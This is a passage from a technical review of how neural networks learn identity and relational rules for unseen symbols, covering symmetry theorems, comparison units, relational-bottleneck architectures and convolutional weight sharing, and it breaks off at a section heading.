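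Suppose a network has one hidden unit and uses one-hot codes, and that the weight from the second-position Y unit starts at 0.03 and the weight from the second-position Z unit at −0.02. A second network trains on the swapped data and starts with these two weights swapped as well. On every example, its hidden unit receives the same total as in the first network, so the second network makes the same errors and the same weight changes, except that the two weights stay swapped. After training, the second network gives YZ exactly the score that the first gives YY.

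Since the starting weights are random, the pair 0.03 and −0.02 is just as likely as −0.02 and 0.03. Over many runs, networks trained on the swapped data therefore produce the same spread of scores for YZ as networks trained on the original data produce for YY. The theorem requires this invariance. The swap happens before the first hidden layer, so the invariance holds however many layers follow, which explains why depth made no difference in the experiment.

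### Codes at right angles

According to training independence, learners fail with one-hot codes because some input units are never active. Brugiapaglia and colleagues showed that the problem extends beyond one-hot codes. Two codes are orthogonal, or at right angles, if multiplying them place by place and adding the results gives 0. One-hot codes are orthogonal, but so are many codes in which every unit is active.

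Suppose the code for A is (0.6, 0.8) and the code for Y is (0.8, −0.6). They are orthogonal because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Training on A changes the weights of both input units, in proportion to 0.6 and 0.8. If the changes are 0.06 and 0.08, the total that Y sends to the hidden unit changes by 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.08 = 0. The network's first response to Y is therefore the same as before training, even though Y uses the same two input units as A.

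Brugiapaglia and colleagues compared three 26-unit codes, using the same 24 good and 48 bad words and 40 repetitions. The first was the one-hot code. The second, the Haar code, used 26 random vectors at right angles to one another, so nearly every unit was active for every letter. The third switched on three random units for each letter.

The networks learned the training words almost perfectly with all three codes. With one-hot and Haar codes, their scores for words containing Y and Z showed no pattern. With the three-unit code, they gave YY and ZZ higher average scores than YZ and ZY, but the two groups were far from cleanly separated. The three-unit codes are not orthogonal, so swapping Y and Z is no longer just a rotation or reflection of the inputs, and the proof for gradient descent does not apply.

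That result looks better than the one Tupper and Shahriari got with random bits. But the experiments differed in their hidden units and training method as well as their codes (random 26-bit strings have about 13 active units instead of three), so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

The codes that must fail depend on the training method. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), Li, Zhang and Arora studied the same property under the name "equivariant algorithms" and worked out which methods have it. The last column below applies their list to the two-letter task.

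| Change that makes no difference to the learner | Training methods | Starting weights in the first layer | Codes for which YY and YZ tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping input units | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent draws from one distribution | One-hot |
| Rotating or reflecting the inputs | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent draws from a normal distribution | Any orthogonal codes of equal length |
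| Any linear change that can be undone | Newton's method | All zero | Any codes of which none is a weighted sum of the others |

Adam and AdaGrad adjust the step size separately for each weight, so rotating the inputs can change what a network learns. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, so the theorem does not cover the failure with Haar codes, which they found by experiment.

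Li and colleagues also explain the middle row more intuitively. If rotations make no difference, the prediction for a new input can depend only on its overlap (the place-by-place product described above) with each training input. With one-hot codes and no Y or Z in training, YY, YZ, ZY and ZZ all have an overlap of 0 with every training word, so the learner makes the same prediction for all four.

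### Words as graphs

*Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli, 2023) extended the work to graph neural networks. These networks take a set of linked nodes as input and update each node using its own activity and that of its neighbours. A two-letter word becomes two linked nodes, each holding the code of one letter. Both nodes use the same two tables of weights, G for their own letter and H for the neighbour's.

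In 40 trials for each design and depth, the networks again failed to generalise to Y and Z with one-hot and Haar codes. They did best with codes that had six active units per letter, and somewhat less well with codes of 16 random graded values. D'Inverno and colleagues present the failures as confirming a theorem that these networks must score YY and YZ equally when the codes are orthogonal.

The proof of that theorem has a gap, however. It shows that swapping the weights for Y and Z leaves the distribution of each table unchanged, but then applies the swap only to the second letter, even though both letters pass through the same tables. For YY, both nodes compute G·Y + H·Y, so their activities are identical. For YZ, the first node computes G·Y + H·Z and the second computes G·Z + H·Y, which usually differ. A unit that subtracts one node's activity from the other's would therefore get exactly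 0 for YY, as it does for AA, and usually something else for YZ, even if the weights for Y and Z are still random.

One of the two designs in the experiments does compute this difference. It should give YY exactly the same score as AA according to its published equations, which is hard to reconcile with the reported failure. The other design adds the two activities. With a single layer and one-hot codes, the sums for YY and YZ differ in spread but have the same average, which may be why its results looked like those the theorem predicts.

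The same study includes a task without letters. Each input is two rings of nodes joined by a link, and the network has to determine whether the rings have the same number of nodes. D'Inverno and colleagues proved that there is a graph network that can do this, and then tested whether training produces one. With rings of 3 to 8 nodes and one length (5, 6 or 7) left out of training, the subtracting design classified every test item correctly. It also succeeded on rings of 9 nodes after training on lengths up to 8, but made errors once the test included rings of 10 or more.

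A missing ring length is less novel than a missing letter, because the nodes of a seven-node ring look locally like those of any other ring, whereas the one-hot code for Y has nothing in common with the codes for other letters.

### Testing the repairs

Tupper and Shahriari suggest informally that a learner can succeed only if it checks whether the letters are identical or somehow treats the two positions alike. They mention markers, copying and weight sharing as possible fixes. Each breaks the invariance in a slightly different way.

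An identity marker replaces the second letter with "=" whenever it repeats the first, so AA becomes A=, YY becomes Y= and YZ stays the same. Swapping the second-position units for Y and Z then no longer turns one test word into the other, because Y= uses neither unit. A change that turned Y= into YZ but left A= alone would have to depend on the first letter, and there is no reason to expect an ordinary network to be invariant under such a change. YY also shares the marker with every good word in the training data.

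Suppose the training data contain the word YY, rated 1, which turns a comparison unit on. The swap changes the word to YZ but keeps the rating, and the unit turns off. Exchanging two weights cannot make up for that, so the learner may learn something different from the swapped data. The same problem affects a copying mechanism, which can easily learn to write Y after Y but would have to write Z after Y to fit the swapped data.

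When each position has its own weights, a second network could compensate for swapping Y and Z in the second position by exchanging two of that position's weights. If both positions share weights, this exchange also affects the first position, where Y and Z have not moved, so the argument for invariance fails, as the two-node example shows.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of repair in general terms. Forcing the trained network to treat certain inputs alike removes some of the learner's symmetries, which leaves fewer alternatives to choose between. This can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, as Li and colleagues showed with a task that does not involve identity. The task is to determine whether the squares of the first half of the inputs add up to more than those of the second half. Any learner that is unaffected by rotations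 of the inputs needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of inputs. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, needs only a fixed number of examples, however many inputs there are.

### Renaming letters everywhere

Breaking the invariance removes an obstacle to generalising correctly, but doesn't ensure that the network will do so. The crudest way to break it would be to start the second-position weight for Y higher than the one for Z. The network would then tend to prefer YY to YZ, which is right, but also ZY to ZZ, which is wrong.

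Weight sharing avoids such arbitrary preferences, but it doesn't guarantee success. For example, a network that has one weight per letter, uses it in both positions and adds the two results can't represent the rule, even though it shares all its weights. YY scores twice the weight of Y, and YZ scores the weight of Y plus the weight of Z. If both weights still have their random starting values, which average 0, both words score 0 on average.

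Many repaired learners keep a different symmetry, which exchanges Y and Z wherever they occur, turning YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY. By the theorem, an invariant learner trained without either letter must give YY and ZZ the same score, and likewise YZ and ZY. Someone who knows the rule would do the same, but so would a learner that gives every unfamiliar word 0.5, or one that always scores YZ above YY. The theorem no longer rules out success, but whether the learner succeeds depends on its other inductive biases.

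György and colleagues point out that transformers have this symmetry, because their design treats all tokens alike before training. Symmetry under the swap in one position only is the kind that makes a learner fail. A later proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues reaches a related conclusion about fully connected networks.

### Data that mention Y, and codes that overlap

The theorem requires training data that are exactly the same after the swap, so it no longer applies if the data include BY as a bad word but not BZ. Yet BY provides no information about whether YY is good. If anything, it could lead a plain network to give lower scores to words that end in Y. Including both BY and BZ restores the invariance, so YY and YZ must again receive the same score, even though the data now contain both letters in second position.

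A learner can face almost the same difficulty even when its data cover everything. György and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for this case. Suppose a network receives two binary numbers and must decide whether the left one is at least as large as the right one. The rule "the left one is larger" gives the same answer unless the numbers are equal. Swapping the two numbers and reversing all the answers turns one rule into the other, and an ordinary network with suitable random starting weights is invariant under this change.

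Two random 20-digit binary numbers have about a one-in-a-million chance of being equal. Such a network, trained on fewer than about 524,000 random examples, has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to learn the exact rule. It could still be right on nearly every random test, because it would err only in the rare cases where the numbers match. The practical remedy is to choose training examples that include those cases instead of drawing them at random.

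The other gap in the theorem concerns how symbols are encoded. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave each symbol a long list of random graded values and trained a plain network with one hidden layer to judge whether two symbols were the same. Their approximate formula gives an accuracy on entirely new symbols of about 91% after training with three symbols and 97% with five, and their simulations agreed closely.

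Training had in effect produced comparison units in the network. Some hidden units had opposite weights for the two positions, so two identical symbols cancelled out and the unit received 0. This also worked for new symbols because graded codes, as in Negishi's model, use the same input units for every symbol.

This is compatible with the proof about rotations. A rotation that leaves the five training codes in place can still change the part of a new symbol's code that doesn't overlap with them. For plain gradient descent, the theorem therefore implies that the network cannot reliably distinguish two new symbols that overlap equally with every training symbol. Two random symbols almost never overlap equally with all of them, so the network can usually tell the two apart by how they resemble the training symbols.

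Success also depended on how much the hidden weights changed during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call richness. When these weights barely moved, the network needed many more training symbols, and that number grew with the length of the code, at worst as the square of the length. One plausible reason is that the random starting weights still dominate the network's response to a new symbol.

Codes can also come from earlier learning. In one of their tests with photographs, Tong and Pehlevan used features from an image network trained on a separate collection, and asked whether two pictures showed the same kind of object, using kinds that had not occurred in the same–different training. Networks whose hidden weights changed more usually did better here too, except that the most extreme setting did worst, perhaps because it overfitted. The image network had already learned features that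 new kinds of object share with old ones. To apply the theorem fairly to such a system, D would have to include the earlier training data, and a large collection of photographs is unlikely to stay the same when two kinds of object are swapped.

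## Networks that compare elements directly, 2018–2024

Tong and Pehlevan's network developed its own comparison units during training, but training independence prevents a network from doing this for unseen letters in a one-hot code. The alternative is to build the comparison in before training. Weyde and Kopparti did this in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018), after confirming that ordinary networks still failed.

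The experiments used an alphabet of 12 one-hot coded letters, six for training and six for testing. Feedforward networks and three kinds of recurrent network had to tell ABA sequences from other patterns, such as ABB. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but on new letters they were right only 50–55% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. When the recurrent networks had to predict the last letter of a sequence, they never got it right, mainly because they predicted only letters from the training set.

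In another test, all 12 letters were familiar and only their combinations were new. If *ded* was a test item, *ede* was in the training or tuning data. Accuracy stayed at 50%, so inactive input units are only part of the problem. A plain feedforward network receives a three-letter sequence as 36 numbers, and nothing in its design links the fourth number with the sixteenth, although both stand for *d*.

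### A unit that subtracts

Weyde and Kopparti's comparison unit, the *differentiator-rectifier*, takes two inputs and outputs the size of their difference:

f(x, y) = |x − y|.

Each pair of corresponding input units has one such unit. In an alphabet of just A, B, Y and Z, the code for Y is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the code for Z is (0, 0, 0, 1). The four comparison units give 0, 0, 0, 0 for YY and 0, 0, 1, 1 for YZ. A further unit adds up the results for each pair of letters, so its output is 0 for YY and 2 for YZ, just as it is 0 for AA and 2 for AB. None of these connections is trainable, so the output doesn't depend on whether a letter occurred in training.

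A sequence of three letters has three pairs to compare, and with 12 letters this takes 36 comparison units and three sums. The sums identify every possible pattern:

| Pattern | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AAB | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ABA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ABB | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ABC | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting the second column from the first now picks out ABA, because the result is 2 for ABA and 0 or less for everything else. A network no longer has to learn what a match is, but it still has to learn which pattern the task is about.

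### Where to insert the comparisons

Weyde and Kopparti called their scheme Relation Based Patterns and tried three ways of connecting it to an ordinary network. *Early* insertion adds the comparisons to the input, alongside the letters. *Mid* insertion adds the sums to the hidden layer. *Late* insertion also acts on the output and is meant for prediction. The table gives the percentage of test items classified correctly, with ranges across the four kinds of network.

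| Task | No comparison units | Early, separate units | Early, sums | Mid, sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA or another pattern | 50–55 | 50–55 | 65–70 | 100 |
| ABB or another pattern | 50–55 | 50–55 | 65–70 | 100 |
| ABA or ABB | 50 | 50–65 | 75 | 100 |
| ABC or a pattern with a repeat | 50 | 55–65 | 55–70 | 100 |
| ABA or another pattern, familiar letters | 50 | 55–75 | 69–76 | 100 |

The separate units helped less than the sums, so the networks had trouble even working out which differences belonged to the same pair of letters. The sums also worked much better in the hidden layer than at the input, which is more surprising because the information is the same. Weyde and Kopparti do not explain why. One likely reason is that sums in the hidden layer can go straight to the output, where simple arithmetic is enough, while sums at the input first pass through hidden units that also receive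 random, untrained signals from the new letters.

Mid insertion did not solve prediction. Two of the three recurrent networks still scored 0%, and the LSTM reached only 20% on ABA and 22% on ABB. Knowing that the first two letters differ does not help a network to write a third letter whose output unit it has never trained. Late insertion gets around this in three steps:

1. A small trainable network takes the matches among the earlier letters and predicts which of those letters the next one will repeat.
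2. Fixed connections turn "repeats the first letter" into a higher score for whichever letter is in first place.
3. The network adds these scores to its ordinary prediction, using trainable weights.

With late insertion, all three recurrent networks predicted every new letter correctly. Late insertion is in effect a copying mechanism that uses the pattern of repeats to select its source, whereas the pointer-generator of See and colleagues uses attention.

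Networks with comparison units could still learn about particular letters. In a task with four classes, such as "ABA and starting with *a*", mid insertion again scored 100%, compared with 23% and 42% for the two plain networks. The gains were smaller on real sequences. When predicting characters in English books, an LSTM had an average error (cross-entropy) of 3.82 without comparison units, 3.74 with mid insertion and 3.40 with late insertion. Early insertion raised the error to 4.43. On the pitches of folk songs, late insertion lowered the error from 2.559 to 2.524, slightly better than the previous best of 2.547.

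### Equality on its own

In a follow-up, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, Kopparti and Weyde (2019) tested only whether networks could tell if two strings of binary digits were equal. They varied the length of the strings from 2 to 100 digits. Plain networks got 48–55% of the test pairs right, and networks with early insertion got 62–67%. Networks with mid insertion got 100% at every length and needed only a tenth of the data to do so.

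They then tried to improve the plain network. Five hidden layers raised its accuracy to 61%, which their abstract gives as the maximum, though their results also include 68% for a network trained on 95% of the available pairs. Wider layers made no difference. Showing the network every test string beforehand as part of an unequal pair also made no difference, as Tupper and Shahriari's theorem would suggest, since such pairs give no information about whether a string equals itself.

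These failures are hard to reconcile with Tong and Pehlevan's results, in which a plain network learned to recognise equality in new graded codes after training on three to five symbols. The two studies used different codes and different networks. Kopparti and Weyde used at most 100 hidden units in their tests of width and stopped training after 20 passes through the data, when training accuracy was already perfect. Their experiments are good evidence that comparison units make equality easy to learn, but weaker evidence that plain networks cannot learn it from codes of this kind.

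The follow-up also shows that the designer has to know which elements the task requires comparing. Mid insertion reached 100% on judging whether the first number was at least as large as the second, but only 58% on judging whether one string was the reverse of the other, compared with 50% for the plain network. Reversal requires comparing the first digit of one string with the last digit of the other, but the fixed units compare first with first.

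### From fixed wires to a preference

Fixed connections can be a nuisance if the wiring doesn't suit the task. Kopparti and Weyde (2021), in *Relational Weight Priors in Neural Networks for Abstract Pattern Learning*, replaced them with a preference that training can override. Their starting point is that two ordinary hidden units can do the work of one comparison unit:

|x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

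A standard hidden unit that outputs 0 for any negative sum can calculate either half, given weights of +1 and −1 from the two inputs. Kopparti and Weyde wrote these ideal weights into a table D, with zeros everywhere else, and added a penalty to the training error:

total error = classification error + λ × sum of (w − d)²,

where w is each actual weight, d is its ideal value, and λ sets the strength of the preference. In statistical terms this is a *prior*, an assumption about the weights that holds unless the data provide enough evidence against it.

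The penalty also overcomes training independence, because it pulls every weight towards its ideal value even when its input unit is inactive. The weights for *th* or Y therefore move towards their ideal values without any training examples of either.

With this penalty, networks classified new letters perfectly on all five pattern tasks. Starting the weights at their ideal values without the penalty gave only 60–65% accuracy, presumably because training moved the weights of the familiar letters away from those values while the weights of the new letters did not change. The penalty without these starting values also reached 100% on the ABA task, but took about twice as long. Only a fairly strong penalty (a large λ) gave perfect results reliably.

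The benefit on real text was slight. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as an equivalent number of equally likely choices. For an LSTM predicting words from the previous ten, the prior lowered perplexity from 160.4 to 159.2. For characters, it fell from 21.9 to 20.5, which is still very weak for a model of English. The number of hidden units required is also a problem. By Kopparti and Weyde's formula, comparing all pairs in a window of 40 words, each coded as 50 numbers, takes 78,000 hidden units. They describe hidden layers of 50 units, so it is unclear which comparisons the prior covered in the language experiments.

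### Keys without contents

Relation Based Patterns add comparisons to a network that still receives the letters as input. Other designs hide the elements from the later layers. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) describes the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, in which the part that learns the rule never receives the images the rule applies to.

The memory has two columns. One holds *values*, which are codes for the images, and the other holds *keys*, which act as labels. An LSTM called the controller writes the keys. For each image, the network does the following:

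1. An encoder converts the image into its value.
2. The controller produces a key for the image, based only on what it has retrieved so far.
3. The network compares the new value with each value in memory. The score is their dot product, the place-by-place product of two codes added up, and softmax turns the scores into weights.
4. It adds up the stored keys in proportion to these weights and passes the result to the controller for the next step.
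5. It stores the new key beside the new value.

Given an ABA sequence, the controller might label the images "first", "second" and "third". When the last image arrives, its value matches the first value in memory, so the controller receives the key "first". It would receive the same key for any other ABA sequence. Webb and colleagues found that in a trained network, the keys for the first three positions were nearly the same for familiar and new images.

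The network also needs a measure of how good a match is. If memory contains only one image, softmax gives it a weight of 1 however badly it matches, so the controller receives the same key whether the two images are the same or different. The network therefore attaches a confidence value to the key, calculated from the raw match score with a logistic curve. Without this value, it scored 50% on judging whether two images were the same. Starting with a blank entry in memory fixed the problem equally well, because a new image then has something else to match.

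Webb and colleagues used 100 images of written characters and held most of them out of training. The other networks they tested included a transformer, an LSTM and two networks with a different kind of external memory.

| Task | Images held out | Emergent Symbol Binding Network | Best other network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two images the same? | 98 | 100% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Which pair has the same relation as a given pair? | 95 | 95.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
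| Which member of a set of three is missing? | 95 | 99.7% | 34.8% | 25% |
| Which image completes an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern? | 95 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 25% |

In the first row, the network learned from four training problems made of two images, then applied the rule to the other 98 images. It did equally well when the encoder was an untrained network with random weights, because the encoder only has to give different images different codes.

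The results in the table are partly due to *temporal context normalization*, a step that all the networks could use. It takes each feature of the codes, subtracts its average over the images in the problem and divides by its standard deviation. If a problem has two images with values of 3 and 5 on some feature, the values become −1 and +1. If both values are 3, they become 0 and 0. With two images, this step therefore already compares them, because every feature of an identical pair becomes 0 before any learned rescaling. With 95 images held out, normalization raised the transformer's accuracy on the same–different task from 73.7% to 100%. Without normalization, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network didn't learn that task at all, although it still reached 95.2% on the ABA task.

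The results seem to depend on separating keys from values, not just on having a memory. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (Sinha, Webb and Cohen, 2020), an earlier version of the work, compared the design with a Neural Turing Machine, which also reads its memory by similarity but keeps everything in one table. The Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than a plain LSTM on new images.

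### A table of similarities

Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, removed nearly all of this machinery to find out how much was necessary. Their network, CoRelNet, has no memory or controller. It encodes each object, calculates the dot product of every pair of codes and applies softmax to each row of the resulting table. An ordinary feedforward network then takes the table as input and outputs the answer. Altabaa and Lafferty (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, write the table as R = Softmax(ZZᵀ), where each row of Z is the code of one object.

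If A has the code (2, 0) and B has the code (0, 2), the dot product of A with itself is 4 and that of A with B is 0. The sequence ABA produces this table:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Second (B) | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Third (A) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Any two other objects whose codes have the same length and are at right angles to each other produce the same numbers, so the feedforward network cannot distinguish a new ABA sequence from a familiar one.

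Kerg and colleagues trained the network on grids of coloured shapes, each made of five squares, then tested whether it could apply the same rules to shapes made of six. The table shows its accuracy on the new shapes.

| Rule | CoRelNet | Emergent Symbol Binding Network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects are the same | 94.7% | 60.9% | 96.3% |
| The outer two of three objects are the same | 96.6% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
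| Two rows follow the same pattern, such as ABB | 97.7% | 81.1% | 50.3% |
| The darker object is on the left | 99.2% | 49.9% | 96.0% |
| Same or different in colour, and in shape | 47.2% | 31.2% | 89.1% |

CoRelNet's advantage is greatest on the rule about rows, which requires comparing one pattern of repeats with another. It also generalised to some new relations. After training on rows of four objects, at most two of them distinct, it was nearly perfect on rows with three distinct objects. But its accuracy dropped when Kerg and colleagues left both ABAA and ABAB out of the training set.

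Its success with the darker object is odd because the network is supposed to use only similarity. Brightness probably affects the length of a code, and the dot product of a code with itself is its length squared, so some information about contents can leak into the table.

The dot product also had to be symmetric, so that comparing A with B gives the same number as comparing B with A. Kerg and colleagues tried a version in which trainable weights transform the two codes differently before the comparison. This version could have learned the symmetric dot product but didn't, and it generalised worse. They argue that the symmetric version does better because a dot product always scores identical objects higher than different ones. This is guaranteed only for codes of equal magnitude, since (1, 0) scores 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 0).

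### Attention that returns symbols

CoRelNet takes a table of fixed size and produces one output, so it is hard to fit into a model that processes sequences. *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023) brings the same idea to transformers with the *Abstractor*, which changes what attention returns.

Ordinary attention computes a score for each pair of positions, then gives each position a sum of the contents weighted by its scores. The result mixes how strongly objects are related with what they are. The Abstractor computes the same scores but replaces the contents with *symbols*, vectors that refer to objects without describing them. In the simplest version, the first object gets symbol s₁ regardless of what it is, the second gets s₂, and so on. With the weights from the ABA table, the third position receives about half of s₁ and half of s₃. This records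 that the third object matches the first, but not what either object is. Further layers can then detect relations among these relations.

The scores in an Abstractor need not be symmetric, so it can learn order. Altabaa and colleagues created 64 random objects with an arbitrary ranking and trained networks to identify which of two ranked lower. The Abstractor and an asymmetric CoRelNet learned this, but the standard CoRelNet failed completely because it gives two objects the same score in either order. Symmetric scores help with sameness but rule out order, so a designer has to know something about the relation in advance. The Abstractor's code includes a setting that forces symmetry for this reason.

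Every object in the ranking test had appeared in training, and only the pairs were new. The test needed familiar objects because nobody can know where a new object belongs in an arbitrary ranking. The other main result also concerns efficiency with familiar objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer to learn to sort ten objects drawn from a set of 48. A control model that was identical except that it used ordinary attention at the key step did not have this advantage.

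### The bottleneck argument

In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2024), Webb, Frankland and colleagues present all three designs as versions of one principle. A bottleneck passes on only the relations between objects, so the later parts of the network learn from relations alone. CoRelNet computes these relations in one step, while the Emergent Symbol Binding Network works image by image, and this makes CoRelNet easier to train.

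If the later layers receive only a table of similarities R, their output is a function F(R). If YY and AA produce the same table, F must give them the same score, whatever function training produced. A network that has learned that AA is a good word will therefore accept YY too. An identity marker gives a weaker guarantee, because Y= shares a feature with A= but still contains the letter Y, whose weights are untrained.

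This also fits the symmetry proof from the previous section. Exchanging Y and Z in second position turns the table for YY into the table for YZ, so the two words need not get the same score, whereas exchanging them everywhere does not change the table. The proof shows only that a learner with this second symmetry may succeed. With a bottleneck, such a learner must succeed if it has learned the training words and the encoder gives new symbols the same pattern of similarities as old ones.

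The Relation Network, an earlier design, compares pairs without a bottleneck. It passes each pair of codes through an ordinary trainable network, which can learn about particular objects. In experiments by Webb, Sinha and Cohen, its accuracy on same–different problems was nearly perfect with 95 images held out but fell to 66.8% with 98.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen's results support the claim that building in a capacity for binding variables allows a network to learn from very little data. Their broader conclusion, that this capacity is necessary for human-like abstraction, goes beyond those results. They cite work by Chen and colleagues in which less specialised memory networks generalised to new objects after training on a dense enough sample. Later research on varied training data has pursued the possibility that networks can generalise this way without such specialised structure.

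### When one number is not enough

The guarantee can fail when similar codes don't mean the same thing, as in the last row of CoRelNet's results. The network had to report separately whether two objects matched in colour and in shape. A single similarity score cannot show which of the two differs, and CoRelNet got 47.2% right, compared with 89.1% for a transformer that had access to the objects.

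Abstractors address this by calculating several scores for each pair, with separate trainable weights for each score. Altabaa and colleagues tested them on the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if, for each of four attributes, they are all alike or all different. The Abstractor clearly outperformed CoRelNet. When they first trained one score on each attribute, the Abstractor needed only slightly more examples than a network that was given the correct "same" and "different" answers.

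Irrelevant features cause a related problem. Kerg and colleagues gave each object a coloured background and asked about the shapes only. A random encoder was no longer good enough, since it gives identical shapes on different backgrounds different codes. Training the encoder helped, but it had to learn to ignore colour even for shapes that were not in its training data, and it often did well only with a strong penalty that pushed its codes towards zero. Noise has a similar effect on the subtracting unit. If two pictures of one object have the codes (0.9, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.0), the absolute differences add up to 0.2 instead of 0, so the network needs a cutoff for how small a difference counts as a match.

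A strict bottleneck also prevents a network from learning anything that depends on the objects themselves. Such a network could not learn "ABA and starting with *a*", which Weyde and Kopparti's networks learned perfectly because they kept the letters alongside the comparisons. But when Kerg and colleagues added the objects' codes to the table of similarities, accuracy on new objects fell, because the network could again fit the training data by memorising objects.

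Altabaa and colleagues use two streams, an ordinary transformer encoder for contents and an Abstractor for relations, and the decoder draws on both. On school-style mathematics problems, such as expanding polynomials, this model learned faster than two ordinary transformers, one with the same encoder and decoder but no Abstractor, and one enlarged to about the size of the two-stream model. In the best version, the symbols depended partly on the contents, which loosens the bottleneck. The problems used only familiar characters, so the results don't show whether a two-stream model still generalises to unseen ones.

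### Finding the objects and the matching parts

In the experiments with written characters, the network received each image separately, and the designers knew which images belonged together. For the task of matching one pair's relation to another's, Webb, Sinha and Cohen normalized each pair on its own. This step specifies which images to check for sameness and also does most of the comparison.

Later designs have to find the objects themselves. Many use *slot attention*, in which a fixed number of vectors, called slots, compete for regions of a picture until each represents a single object. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) compares several such systems on the same four tasks, with all the objects of a problem in one picture and 95 of the 100 objects held out. The systems include OCRA, an earlier design that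 calculates relations between slots, and the paper's own SLOT-DWN.

| Task | Slots with a transformer | OCRA | SLOT-DWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 68.5% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| Matching relations | 74.0% | 85.3% | 88.5% |
| Missing member of a set | 60.6% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| ABA, ABB or AAA | 78.3% | 92.8% | 91.5% |

The relational designs keep their advantage, but most scores are well below the 95–100% achieved by the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, which received its objects already separated. With 98 objects held out, SLOT-DWN fell to 85.3% on same–different problems and OCRA fell to 66.5%.

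Eren and colleagues also tested a slot-based Abstractor on puzzles similar to those in IQ tests. With one rule to discover, it solved 99.5% of puzzles made of familiar shapes and 92.3% of those made of new ones. With three rules, it solved 88.3% and 78.3%. The moderate drop on new shapes suggests that much of what the network learned was about relations.

SLOT-DWN returns to direct comparison. It turns each slot into a string of bits and sends corresponding bits from two slots to a table with four entries, one for each combination of 0 and 1. Training fills in the tables, and the network uses the same tables for every pair of objects. Sharing the tables was not enough without a fixed pairing of bits. When Eren and colleagues kept the sharing but let the network learn which bits to compare, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 67.1% on the missing-member task and from 88.5% to 65.9% on matching relations.

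## Sharing weights across positions, words and steps, 2018–2026

SLOT-DWN shares its tables across pairs of objects. Convolutional networks, the best-known example of weight sharing, share weights across the positions in an image. One trained on dogs in the bottom right of a picture should also recognise a dog in the top left, although the two dogs have no pixels in common.

### Convolution and pooling

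A convolutional layer works with filters, which are short lists of weights. The layer places a filter over the first few inputs, multiplies each input by the weight above it and adds up the results. It then moves the filter along by one place and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end. A filter with the weights −1 and 1, for example, subtracts each number from the one to its right:

| Input | Output | Largest output |
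|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 −1 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 −1 | 1 |

The second input is the first shifted one place to the right, and its output is also shifted one place to the right. This property is called equivariance, which means that changing the input in a given way changes the output in the matching way. If T is the shift, then conv(Tx) = T conv(x).

The convolutional layer detects a pattern wherever it occurs. A pooling layer then combines the outputs from several positions into one number, usually their maximum or average. Pooling over all positions discards the pattern's location, so the result is invariant, meaning that the shift no longer changes it. In the table, the maximum is 1 in both rows.

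A position can hold several numbers, known as channels, such as the red, green and blue values of a pixel. The filter then has a separate weight for each channel at each position it covers. A filter that covers three colour pixels has nine weights, whether the row contains eight pixels or a thousand.

Kunihiko Fukushima combined the two kinds of layer in 1980 in a network called the Neocognitron. He modelled the layers on two types of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in the visual system.

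### Copying the last digit

Mitchell and Bowers tested this design, which is almost two decades older than Marcus's challenge, on his task of copying binary numbers after training only on even ones. They compared two networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and no hidden units. One had a separate weight for every connection, and the other was convolutional, using a filter with the same weights at every position. Both trained on the 16 even numbers from 00000 to 11110 and were tested on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, both learned the training items perfectly, but on the odd numbers the network with separate weights got 12% right and the convolutional network got 100%.

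The hand calculation for training independence shows why. With separate weights, the training item 00110 raised the fourth digit's weight by 0.0625 and left the fifth digit's weight at its random starting value. If every digit uses the same weight to reach its partner, the two 1s in 00110 each add 0.0625, so the shared weight rises by 0.125. The fifth digit benefits from this increase even though it was 0 in the training item.

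The unconstrained network's 12% is probably luck. Its fifth weight never changes, but in some runs it may start high enough to turn on the last output.

Equivariance explains the success more directly. The number 00001 is 00010 moved one place to the right, so a convolutional layer that turns 00010 into 00010 must also turn 00001 into 00001. This network can compute only a subset of the functions available to the unconstrained one. The subset excludes the rule "copy the first four digits and write 0 at the end", which fits the even numbers as well as copying all five digits does.

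It also excludes some rules that someone might want a network to learn. Reversing 10000 gives 00001, and reversing 01000 gives 00010. Moving the 1 to the right in the input moves it to the left in the output, so a single convolutional layer cannot learn Marcus's reversal task, however many examples it receives.

### Treating words as positions

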